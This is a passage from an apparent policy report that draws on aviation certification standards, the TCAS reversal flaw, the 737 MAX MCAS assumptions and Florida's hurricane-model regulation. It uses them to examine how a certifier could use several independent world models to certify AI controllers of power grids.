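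This credit is much smaller than multiplying probabilities would suggest. If levels were failure rates and the failures were independent, two level C computers would be enough, because two rates of 1 in 100,000 multiply to 1 in 10 billion, but the standard requires two at level B. The saving on each computer is also modest. Level B drops only two of the 71 software objectives, though one of them is an expensive form of testing, and the remaining objectives need less independent checking.

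Aviation therefore multiplies failure rates only for random breakdowns, not for design mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components. The credit that dissimilar designs get for protecting against design mistakes is based on engineering judgement. No published measurement seems to show that two level B items are as safe as one level A item.

ARP4754A also distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, as wheel brakes and reverse thrust do. Items are independent if separate developers build them differently, even if they perform the same function. Each kind earns credit only for the mistakes it can prevent:

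| What is independent | Level for the requirements | Level for the items |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and items | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B |
| Functions only | A and C, or B and B | A for whatever the functions share |
| Items only | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Neither | A | A |

If two teams program their computers from the same requirements, the manufacturer must check those requirements as rigorously as if there were only one computer.

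A manufacturer can also use a single item at level A, but may then have to show that its process includes enough independent checking. According to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, ARP4754B recommends that people who did not write the requirements check them at levels A and B. It also recommends that people who did not build the system check the finished version against all level A requirements and the level B safety requirements. Independent review can thus partly replace a second design. By the same reasoning, a certifier could accept one world model with very thorough independent validation, or two with slightly less, but not three that each had only a light check.

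### Searching for shared causes

To earn the credit, a manufacturer must show that its items are independent. Common-mode analysis, part of the safety assessment, tests this. Engineers usually start from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. Where an accident requires two failures at once, the calculation multiplies their probabilities, which assumes they are independent. The analysts therefore look for anything that could cause both, using a checklist that includes requirements, suppliers, programming tools, power supplies, temperature and maintenance staff. For each entry, the manufacturer must either explain why it can't cause both failures or change the design.

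Even a rare shared cause can make two systems fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures have a cause that stops both computers, they fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion hours for a catastrophic condition. Even if only one failure in 10,000 has such a cause, shared failures alone reach that limit.

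No manufacturer could measure such a small share by waiting for failures. Engineers instead argue from physical separation, such as separate wiring and power supplies. These arguments are weaker for software, because physically separating two programs doesn't prevent the same misunderstanding from affecting both. Ashmore and colleagues note that ARP4761, the earlier version of the safety-assessment standard, helps engineers find elements that might fail together but doesn't describe how to protect software from such failures.

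The FAA is also concerned about backups that fail without anyone noticing. One way to satisfy its guidance is to keep the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. A second world model can also be wrong without anyone noticing while the first one is right. A certifier should therefore keep testing it against measurements from the grid, even in years when the two models never disagree.

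### Dissimilar software in practice

DO-178C allows manufacturers to use N-version programming, which it calls dissimilar software. But it warns that work done before the programs diverge, such as writing the requirements, can still introduce the same error into all of them. It also notes that there is usually no way to measure how dissimilar two programs are, or how much protection that gives. According to Ashmore and colleagues, manufacturers therefore usually treat dissimilarity as protection on top of the standard's other activities.

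That caution fits the evidence from Knight and Leveson's experiment and from a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla, which Ashmore and colleagues describe. Van der Meulen and Revilla examined more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website and found that using several versions helped less as the individual programs became more reliable.

Bishop lists Airbus flight controls among the real systems that use diverse software. The Airbus A330 has three primary flight-control computers and two secondary ones with different hardware and software. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and shuts down if the channels disagree so that another computer can take over.

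Stopping when versions disagree can be safer than taking a majority vote. Bishop considers a case where half of all versions contain no faults and the rest share the same fault. A pair that stops when its members disagree is then safe 75% of the time, because it is unsafe only if both are faulty. A majority vote among three is right only 50% of the time. A certifier can usually stop on disagreement, since refusing an AI system is normally safe, but an aeroplane in flight always needs another computer to take over when a pair stops.

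In June 2020 all three primary computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic brakes, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Investigators traced the failure to the check that compares each computer's command and monitoring channels. The channels were slightly out of step and calculated different rudder commands, so the check shut down each computer in turn. The secondary computers could still steer, but they did not provide the lost braking functions. Similarly, a second world model would not protect against hazards it leaves out, and a fault in the software that compares two models could disable both.

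The A330 software had already run on more than 8.7 million flights without another failure of this kind. Even that record shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than once in about 2.9 million flights.

Boeing instead used one program on different processors for the 777. Each of the plane's three primary flight computers contains three processors of different makes, and Boeing used a different compiler to translate the program for each. This protects against a fault in one processor or compiler, but not against mistakes in the program itself, which Boeing relied on rigorous development to prevent. Boeing had planned for separate teams to write different programs, but dropped the plan because the teams asked for so many clarifications of the requirements that they were losing their independence.

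Bishop's review describes a NASA experiment in which teams asked an average of 150 questions each, and a later flight-control experiment in which they asked only 11. Providers of world models would also have questions about the certifier's brief, and each answer could lead them all to make the same assumption. A certifier should record these answers and check them as carefully as it checks the brief.

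### What EASA asks of a simulation

Aircraft manufacturers also use models as evidence, and these resemble world models more closely than flight software does. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum numbered CM-S-014, covers structural models of large aeroplanes. Manufacturers use them to predict, for example, how a wing bends under load or what happens when a bird hits it.

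The memorandum is still a draft. EASA took comments on it for three weeks in July and August 2020. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed it as under comment review on 17 December 2025, and *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) includes it among future developments. Even a final version would be guidance rather than law. But the draft describes what EASA's structural experts look for, and combining tests with calculations is already established practice.

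The manufacturer first has to define the model's intended use, because EASA judges accuracy relative to that use. The manufacturer must then show that the software solves its equations correctly, and compare the results with physical tests. EASA describes a pyramid of tests, with many small material samples at the bottom, then joints and larger parts, and sometimes a whole aircraft at the top. If engineers tested only a complete wing, two errors in the model might cancel out and go unnoticed. A grid model could have a similar pyramid, from single cables and transformers, through substations, to a planned outage across a region.

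EASA wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that they cannot adjust the model to match. For static strength, it says the industry commonly accepts predicted deformations within 5% of the measured ones, and predicted strains within 10%. These are not fixed limits, and a larger difference may be acceptable in a part that isn't critical. If the predictions are too far from the measurements, the manufacturer may adjust the model, but must justify the method. Changing parameters until the results agree can produce a model that works only for the tests already done.

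Manufacturers should also give error bands for both the tests and the calculations. Overlapping bands are usually a good sign, though EASA points out that both results could still be wrong. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most and need the most careful measurement.

Aviation's treatment of uncertainty carries over less well to AI. Manufacturers rarely calculate the full range of possible results, a method that EASA describes as mostly confined to research. Instead, they use cautious assumptions and safety factors, for example by designing a wing for more than the highest load they expect in service. A certificate for a power grid would need a probability, and safety margins on individual lines can't make up for linked failures that the model leaves out.

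### The limits of a validated model

Once a model has passed these checks, the manufacturer must say where it remains valid. EASA calls the range of conditions covered by the evidence the validation domain, and distinguishes three situations:

| Intended use | EASA's example | Possible example for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Load cases less critical than those tested | Storms milder than those used to validate the model |
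| Partly outside | A heavier version of an approved aeroplane | Demand slightly above the highest on record |
| Well outside | A bird strike on composite material, predicted with a model validated for metal | An AI system that switches lines in ways no operator has tried |

If the intended use is well outside the domain, the manufacturer needs more evidence, usually from new tests. Uses partly outside the domain are the hardest to judge, and EASA expects long discussions with manufacturers about them. One solution is to require more tests whenever the model predicts a strain above a set threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowed. EASA also warns that many minor changes can add up to a major one. If a provider updates its world model every week, a certifier could likewise assess the combined effect of the updates.

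Some extrapolation is normal in other industries. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) describes how a Swedish institute certifies scaffolding. Engineers load a structure 8 metres high until it fails, and accept their model if its predictions are within 10% of the measurements. They then use the model to calculate the strength of scaffolding 24 metres high. The physics of steel tubes gives them a reason to trust the larger calculation. There might be no such reason to trust a neural network trained on grid records when conditions differ from those in the records.

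SAE International published *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (ARP7094) in February 2025, mainly for new kinds of aircraft such as air taxis. The 35-page text leaves out structures, which are the subject of EASA's draft.

Under ARP7094, a simulator that an authority has approved for training pilots does not automatically count as good evidence for certifying an aircraft, so the manufacturer must justify it again for that purpose. Similarly, a world model that grid operators already trust for planning maintenance would need new validation before a certifier used it to judge an AI system.

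For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) bases the requirements on a simulation's influence, predictability and credibility. Broadly, a model needs stronger evidence if the approval depends heavily on it or if it has to make predictions for conditions far from those tested.

### Who builds the model and who checks it

Aircraft manufacturers normally supply their own models, each validated for a stated use, and the aviation authority reviews the evidence. EASA checks only the results that manufacturers submit and does not approve simulation software. According to Santandrea and colleagues, certification bodies in many industries usually receive written reports instead of the models, and may have to treat a model as a black box.

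The review is also selective. A manufacturer may produce about 1,500 documents to certify an aircraft, and EASA may review 40–70% of them, according to Garcia. The share depends on how new and complex the design is and on the manufacturer's record. Certifying a large aeroplane typically takes five years.

An aircraft maker has an incentive to understate risk, as do banks that use their own models. But it also has to test physical wings and fly the aircraft, so a model that is too optimistic about an ordinary load is likely to fail when compared with the test results. An AI developer that supplied its own model of a national power grid would face much weaker checks, because nobody can cause a major blackout to test a prediction. Aviation is therefore a poor precedent for letting AI developers supply their own world models, except for the parts they can test physically.

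Modellers can follow every rule and still disagree. Santandrea and colleagues describe a study in which some laboratories tested steel beams in fire while other teams simulated the same tests. The simulated results varied more than the measured ones, and in about 13% of cases they made the beam look safer than the tests did. Both the tests and the simulations complied with every regulation and standard, so a certifier could have accepted either. The main lesson was that certification needs specific criteria for simulations.

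Manufacturers' models are also less separate than they seem. According to EASA, most manufacturers use the same commercial software packages and leave the software's developer to check the code. Garcia describes one method of calculating airflow as the certification standard for flutter, a dangerous vibration of wings and tails. A mistake in a popular package could therefore affect several manufacturers. But many users can find and report it, and each manufacturer compares the results with its own tests.

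### Two providers that use the same base AI model

Suppose two providers with separate staff and sensors have used the same base AI model to write most of the equations in their power grid models. A developer's controller passes under both grid models, and the developer asks the certifier to count the passes as independent evidence.

A certifier following the aviation rules would refuse until someone had shown that the models don't share important mistakes. The separate staff and sensors count in the providers' favour, but the providers share a base AI model. By the logic of ARP4754A, that model would need level A on its own, as software shared by two aircraft functions does. No developer can currently show that a large language model meets level A, because this involves tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and the billions of numbers in a trained network don't correspond to individual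 requirements.

Under DO-178C, a programming tool does not need its own approval if people fully check what it produces. Each provider could instead treat the base AI model as such a tool and have engineers check every equation against physics and measurements. This would catch many wrong equations, but the engineers might not notice if the AI had left one out, such as an equation for storms that take down two lines at once. They should therefore draw up their own list of hazards before they see what the AI has written.

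A common-mode analysis would also cover the providers' other links:

| Possible shared cause | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| The same base AI model | Engineers derive the main equations without it and compare the results |
| The same brief | Independent experts check the brief as rigorously as if there were one provider |
| The same weather records | One provider uses its own sensors, or an expert audits the records |
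| The same simulation software | Both providers test it on problems with known answers |
| The same validators | Each model has a separate validation team |

Switching one provider to another company's AI might not help much, since changing company made little difference in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A model that engineers build by hand from physics would give the certifier a better argument, although its builders could still work from the same brief and weather records as the other provider.

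If each world model overlooks one dangerous command in 1,000, and a tenth of these oversights are shared because they come from the base AI model, then both models overlook about one dangerous command in 10,000. That is ten times better than one model, but 100 times worse than if their oversights were independent. For shared oversights to fall to one in a million, the base AI model could cause only one in 1,000 of each model's oversights, a share far too small to measure with the storms on record.

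A certifier could therefore require a system to pass under both world models without multiplying the models' error rates in the certificate. If the common-mode analysis were convincing, the certifier could accept slightly less validation of each model, or full validation of one and a lighter check of the other. If the providers could not rule out important mistakes from the base AI model, each world model would need the same validation as if it were the only one.

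## When aviation relied on shared models

Airliners around the world carry collision-avoidance software built to one standard, and aircraft makers in many countries may rely on the same assumptions about how quickly pilots react. A flaw in the software and a mistaken assumption about pilots each contributed to fatal accidents. The two cases show which errors a second model can catch and which it will probably miss.

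### Measuring collision avoidance in simulated encounters

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, typically 25 to 30 seconds before the closest point of approach.

Near-collisions are too rare to test TCAS on, so engineers simulate them with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to one another. They use radar recordings to estimate how often aircraft approach each other at various altitudes, speeds and climb rates. A computer then draws a million or more encounters from those frequencies and runs each one with and without TCAS. Kochenderfer (2009), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, stresses that such simulations depend on the model reflecting how aircraft move at close range.

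A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, define the main measure of TCAS's performance:

Risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with TCAS) / P(near mid-air collision without TCAS)

Under international guidelines, TCAS should prevent 90 of every 100 near mid-air collisions and cause no more than two new ones. That would leave up to 12, a risk ratio of up to 12%. A risk ratio holds only for the encounter model, equipment and pilot behaviour used in the simulation that produced it.

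Pilot behaviour matters a great deal. The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g to the advised climb rate. If an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute comes 25 seconds before the aircraft are closest, this pilot gains about 460 feet by that point. A slower pilot used in some simulations waits nine seconds, climbs at only 500 feet per minute and gains about 130 feet.

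Part of TCAS has to be standard because two aircraft that both climb can still collide. Their units exchange messages, and if both choose the same direction, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its direction and the other reverses. Different versions of TCAS can fly together as long as they follow this rule. The models used to test TCAS do not have to match. Two AI controllers at opposite ends of a power line would also need a common rule for which one disconnects it, but a certifier could test them in several world models.

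### How a European team found the reversal flaw

Version 7 of TCAS introduced advisory reversals for encounters between two equipped aircraft. If one pilot ignored an advisory to climb and descended instead, TCAS could change the other pilot's advisory from descend to climb.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested this logic for the FAA on about two million simulated encounters derived from American radar tracks. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) describes problems the tests exposed in early drafts. In one encounter the advisories reversed three times, so the designers allowed only one reversal. The final version's results were "very good" when one pilot was unresponsive. Lincoln judged all the remaining groups of failures either unlikely to occur or impossible to fix.

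When Europe began requiring version 7 in 2000, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, started its own project to look for problems. *EMOTION-7 Final Report* (Arino, 2003) describes a weakness the team found within months. If one pilot disobeyed, the reversal could come too late or not at all. In one simulated encounter, it came two seconds after the aircraft were closest.

The team had selected encounters in which one pilot disobeyed and TCAS issued a reversal. In one set of these, the risk ratio was 225%, so near mid-air collisions were more than twice as frequent with TCAS as without it. When the team switched reversals off, the ratio rose to 425%.

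These figures help explain why Lincoln's results had looked good. Lincoln compared version 7 with the previous version, which had no reversals between equipped aircraft, and adding them was a clear improvement. The European team compared version 7 with having no TCAS. Its selection of encounters with reversals also made TCAS look worse than it was overall, because reversals happen only when an encounter is already going badly. Across all encounters with one disobedient pilot, the risk ratio was 11% in one encounter model and 19% in another.

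A second team found the flaw because it examined the hard cases separately, not because it used a different encounter model. The flaw appeared both in Europe's own model and in the standard model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The FAA's test centre also reproduced it after the Europeans sent their cases.

New data then showed that the flaw mattered in practice. The European team spent 2000 to 2002 demonstrating to the FAA that such encounters were realistic. It identified six from 2001 and 2002, some of them through a monitoring programme with British Airways. The last was a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, when a Tupolev crew descended despite an advisory to climb while a Boeing 757 was also descending. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, found that TCAS had worked as specified but did not reverse its advisories. One reason, according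 to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), is that version 7 would not reverse an advisory while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

Even a few real events can reveal a serious risk. One large European airline had two such events in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 per million hours. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that each had a 0.46% chance of ending in a collision, which implies about one collision in Europe every four years. Two events are a small sample, so the true rate could be about one-eighth as high. Even then, there would be 2.6 collisions per billion flight hours, above the FAA's limit of one per billion for catastrophic failures.

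### What other encounter models added

A different encounter model did help with the correction. The European team proposed a fix in October 2000, but it had a harmful side effect in one class of encounters from the US airspace model. Chabert reports that a revised fix handled all the problem encounters the FAA supplied.

Several organisations then tested the revised fix. The table shows risk ratios when both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot does not respond.

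| Team | Encounter model | Version 7 | With the fix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE (US) | US | 9.7% | 8.1% | 16% |
| Lincoln Laboratory (US) | European | 23.1% | 20.2% | 13% |
| Lincoln Laboratory (US) | ICAO | 42.2% | 32.0% | 24% |
| European team | US-like | 12.6% | 9.1% | 28% |
| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% | 12% |
| European team | ICAO | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |

The fix did better in every test, but estimates of the risk varied widely. Even with the ICAO model, Lincoln's figure for version 7 was almost four times the European one, perhaps because the teams set up their simulations differently. Comparing two versions in one simulator is easier than measuring absolute risk, because some of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. But a certifier needs the absolute figure, as is the case with banks' risk estimates.

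Agreement between the models also depended on their assumptions about pilots. When both simulated pilots obeyed, the fix lowered the risk ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points in any of five sets of results. If every team had simulated only obedient pilots, they would all have concluded that the fix was hardly worth making.

Real pilots were much less reliable. Lincoln's recordings of traffic around Boston showed that most failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved the wrong way. Lincoln estimated that the fix was worthwhile if pilots followed fewer than about 99% of advisories. Londner and Moss later warned in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the usual pilot models treat all encounters alike, and so can understate the risk in those where pilots are unlikely to respond. They built their model from radar recordings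 instead.

The correction was slow to reach aircraft. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that US and European standards bodies agreed on the new version in March 2008. To keep flying in European airspace, aircraft with version 7 had to upgrade by December 2015, according to the NBAA (2012), a US business aviation association. That deadline came more than 15 years after the European team found the flaw. Engineers had only one design to correct, but the authorities first had to agree on the evidence, and airlines then had to update their fleets. The provider of a reference world model might face the same argument over whether the dangerous cases were realistic.

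American and European encounter models have since become more alike. Lincoln built a new US model, described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). Eurocontrol later adapted it using more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, according to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*. The European data can correct for differences in traffic, but both models could share mistakes in their structure. The European validation simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, which makes chance errors small but doesn't reduce structural ones.

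### A proof about ACAS X

That validation was for a version of ACAS X, the FAA's successor to TCAS. Engineers use a statistical model of aircraft motion to calculate the best advisory for each situation in advance, and ACAS X looks up the advisory in a table. The advisories are therefore fitted to that model and may be fitted to its errors as well.

To cover every encounter a model allows, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues defined the situations in which an advisory is safe and proved a theorem about them. As given in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the theorem is that if the encounter starts with a safe advisory and each new advisory passes the same safety test, the aircraft never collide, however long they keep moving.

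The theorem covers any system whose advisories pass the test, so someone still has to check each system. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checked neural networks that issue collision advisories. Each check took between 47 seconds and five minutes and either proved the network safe or found every counterexample. In one counterexample, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then unsafely switched to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

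This is close to what guaranteed-safe AI would do for a power grid, and in both cases the guarantee applies only where the proof's assumptions hold. The proofs about ACAS X rest on assumptions about pilots, including how quickly they react. A proof that assumes pilots follow their advisories would not cover a crew that does the opposite, as the Tupolev's did.

### Pilot reactions and the Boeing 737 MAX

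A mistaken assumption about pilots also played a part in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

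Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation board, lists four assumptions behind its hazard assessment:

- Pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column.
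- They would follow the emergency procedure that they had memorised.

On this basis, Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the FAA's single-failure rule would have stopped the company from relying on one sensor.

The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed reaction time to guidance for test flights. Test pilots often allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before they respond. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded within four seconds would have to correct just over one degree.

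On the accident flights, the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds, which comes to about 2.5 degrees at that rate. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on ordinary flights. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to react, even to events they expected.

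Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed the whole problem because engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor fault. In the accidents, that fault also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, as well as airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

If pilots switch off the electric trim, they must move the stabiliser by turning a wheel, which gets harder at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the forces on this wheel. This finding concerns one company's device and includes no evidence that the flaw came from data shared with other simulators. However, Boeing had announced corrections to its 737 MAX simulator software in May 2019, so airlines' training simulators may have shared a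 fault.

Boeing made the same four assumptions for all its models, consistent with FAA guidance. The NTSB warned that other manufacturers, including those abroad, may have relied on similar assumptions, because regulators often align their guidance. It asked the FAA to notify authorities in other countries so they could check their own procedures.

### When other authorities checked for themselves

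Other countries had often relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. In *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, AviationPros called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. The FAA also set up an independent board of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In the conclusions of its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two problems.

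The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, after about 20 months on the ground. EASA cleared it ten weeks later, after its own review. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column, which had distracted the accident crews. Boeing also agreed to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures. These changes seem worth a ten-week delay, although the review itself took longer, since EASA's experts had started work long before the FAA decided.

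Reviews by several regulators are not always independent checks. The FAA, EASA and Canada's regulator had all reviewed how Boeing developed the MAX before the joint review began. If they all accept the same guidance on pilot reaction times, an extra approval adds little protection against a mistake in that guidance.

### What a second model would have caught

A second simulator from a separate team might well have exposed the missing wheel forces, because its pilots would have found the wheel harder to turn. A second hazard assessment would probably have repeated the mistake about reaction times if it had used the FAA's figures. Finding that mistake required testing ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was about to fail, with all the alerts the faulty sensor would cause.

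Fixing other weaknesses required better review. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds without updating all the certification documents. The FAA delegated approval of important MCAS safety documents to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for all the company's aircraft programmes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

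The certification rules also focused on the parts of the aircraft that had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had kept the sensor from the previous 737, so it fell into neither group, even though MCAS now depended on it. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover anything that can affect a changed part. The same problem could arise when a developer uses a new AI controller with an established world model of the grid. The controller may depend on a part of the model that hardly mattered before, so validators should check that part again.

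For AI, the equivalent of assuming that pilots respond within four seconds might be an assumption about how quickly control-room staff take over from a faulty system. Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, and a major blackout follows unless staff take over within a minute. If the certifier tells three model providers to assume that staff are too slow 1% of the time, all three models will put the yearly risk of a blackout at 0.1%. If unannounced drills show that staff are too slow 30% of the time, the risk is 3%, and all three models understate it by a factor of 30. A fourth provider given the same assumption would make the same mistake, but a few dozen drills would reveal it.

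## Competing models under a common standard

Rival providers can keep their own world models while using the same format, running the same tests and disclosing the same facts. Florida has regulated hurricane models this way since the 1990s. Insurers use the models to set home premiums because a severe hurricane hits any one town too rarely for past claims to show the risk. A hurricane model simulates tens of thousands of years of storms, estimates the wind at each insured building, and calculates the damage and the insurer's payout. A world model of a power grid would have to predict storm damage in much the same way.

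### How Florida accepts a hurricane model

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, one of its purposes is to resolve conflicts among actuaries over how to project losses.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises its standards every two years. The latest, in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), fall into six groups: general requirements, meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, insurance calculations and software. One standard covers the use of AI and another AI-based software engineering.

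A provider submits evidence that its model meets each standard and fills in standard forms showing the losses the model estimates for past hurricanes and for the property that Florida's insurers cover. The commission's team of eleven meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists then audits the model at the provider's offices, where they can examine trade secrets that the provider would not show its competitors. The team tells the provider if the model fails a standard, but may not say how to fix it. This rule probably helps keep the models different, since the same team might otherwise recommend the same solution to every provider.

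The commission discusses trade secrets in a closed meeting and then votes in public. To be accepted, a model must win a majority vote on every standard. Under the 2025 standards, providers had to apply by 1 November 2026. The audits run from January to April 2027, and the commission votes by July. Acceptance lasts until November 2029.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026) lists hurricane models from six organisations. Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company (KCC) and Aon's Impact Forecasting are companies, and Florida International University submits a public model. Three of the six also have accepted flood models.

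Acceptance covers only one version of a model. Moody's has thirteen entries for one hurricane model because it kept updating the software that runs it. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) describes a short review of one update, in which the acting chair and two members of the audit team agreed that the new software appeared equivalent to the old. Approval took six days. A certifier of AI systems could use a similar short review when a provider changes its software but not its world model.

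The process has two gaps. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, so a model could pass while omitting a hazard that the standards also omit. It also reviews each model separately, so two models can both pass while contradicting each other.

### How far accepted models differ

The flood models show how large such a contradiction can be. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) compared the average yearly loss that each model predicts per $1,000 of insured property in Florida. The figure was $2.20 for Aon's model, $1.81 for the public one and $0.17 for KCC's, about a thirteenth of Aon's. The paper cites version 1.0 of KCC's model, and the commission now accepts version 2.0, so the gap may have changed.

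KCC assumed that water 15 feet deep causes damage of at most 56.8% of a property's insured value, compared with 72% in the public model and 73.7% in Aon's. At that depth the difference is only a factor of 1.3, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere. One possible source is KCC's storm surge method, which generated peak water heights statistically and filled connected low-lying land to those heights instead of simulating how the water moves.

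Models with similar state totals can still disagree about particular places. The totals from Aon and the public model differ by about a fifth, but their estimates across Florida's ZIP codes have a correlation of only about 0.69. For Aon and KCC, the correlation is about 0.32. In some ZIP codes, one model predicted almost no loss while another predicted nearly $100 per $1,000. An insurer with customers across the state may be able to tolerate this because local errors partly cancel, but an AI system's certificate concerns one grid, where the errors might not cancel.

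Past claims do not fully show which models are right. Dusseau and colleagues found that three models used to price federal flood insurance predicted an average loss of $1.80 per $1,000, within 4% of the $1.74 they calculated from claims since 1978. Claims since 2000 give an average of $2.37, which would make that prediction 24% too low.

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives the clearest comparison for hurricane winds, with results from four companies' models for the same insured buildings on the Texas coast. The figures include losses from severe thunderstorms and assume long-term average hurricane activity.

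| Model | Average yearly loss | Loss exceeded one year in 50 | Loss exceeded one year in 1,000 | Change in average loss since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $465 million | $4.7 billion | $21.9 billion | +20.2% |
| Moody's RMS | $374 million | $3.9 billion | $20.2 billion | +3.7% |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | $3.4 billion | $15.5 billion | +9.4% |
| Cotality | $296 million | $3.2 billion | $13.9 billion | +0.4% |

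Verisk's average is 57% higher than Cotality's. A year earlier, the highest average was 31% above the lowest. Impact Forecasting used the same version of its model in both years, so the 9.4% rise in its average reflects only the growth in insured property. If that growth affected all four models equally, Verisk's update raised its average by about 10%, while Cotality's lowered its average by about 8%. Providers' estimates can therefore diverge as they improve their models, even though they all study the same storms.

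### From several estimates to one decision

Texas law requires the association to have enough money to cover a loss that it would expect to exceed in only one year in 50. A committee recommended weighting the highest and lowest of the four models' estimates at 20% each and the middle two at 30% each, then adding 15% for the cost of handling claims, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025). With the figures in the table, this comes to about $4.3 billion.

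Combining models also limits the effect of any one provider's update. The committee's weights, applied to both years' results, give a rise of 5%. A single provider's model would have given anything from a fall of 0.2% to a rise of 9.4%, depending on the provider.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund is a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) ranks all six accepted models by the losses they predict for the fund and weights them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. When the fund began using two new models in 2026, it also tightened the limit on how much its price differences between building types could change in one year.

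These weights would suit a certifier less well. Suppose five grid models put the yearly risk of a major blackout at 1 in 1,000, and a sixth puts it at 1 in 100 because it alone includes storms that take down two lines at once. Florida's weights give a combined risk of about 1 in 690. If the sixth model is right, the true risk is about seven times higher. Premiums that are too low in one year can rise in the next, but a certifier can't make up for a blackout by being stricter afterwards.

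A simple average would give 1 in 400, which is closer but still four times too low. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), as filed, would require the fund to average the results of all accepted models. If that meant equal weights, the highest and lowest models would each count for 17% instead of 5%. Legislators may also take an interest in how a certifier combines its models.

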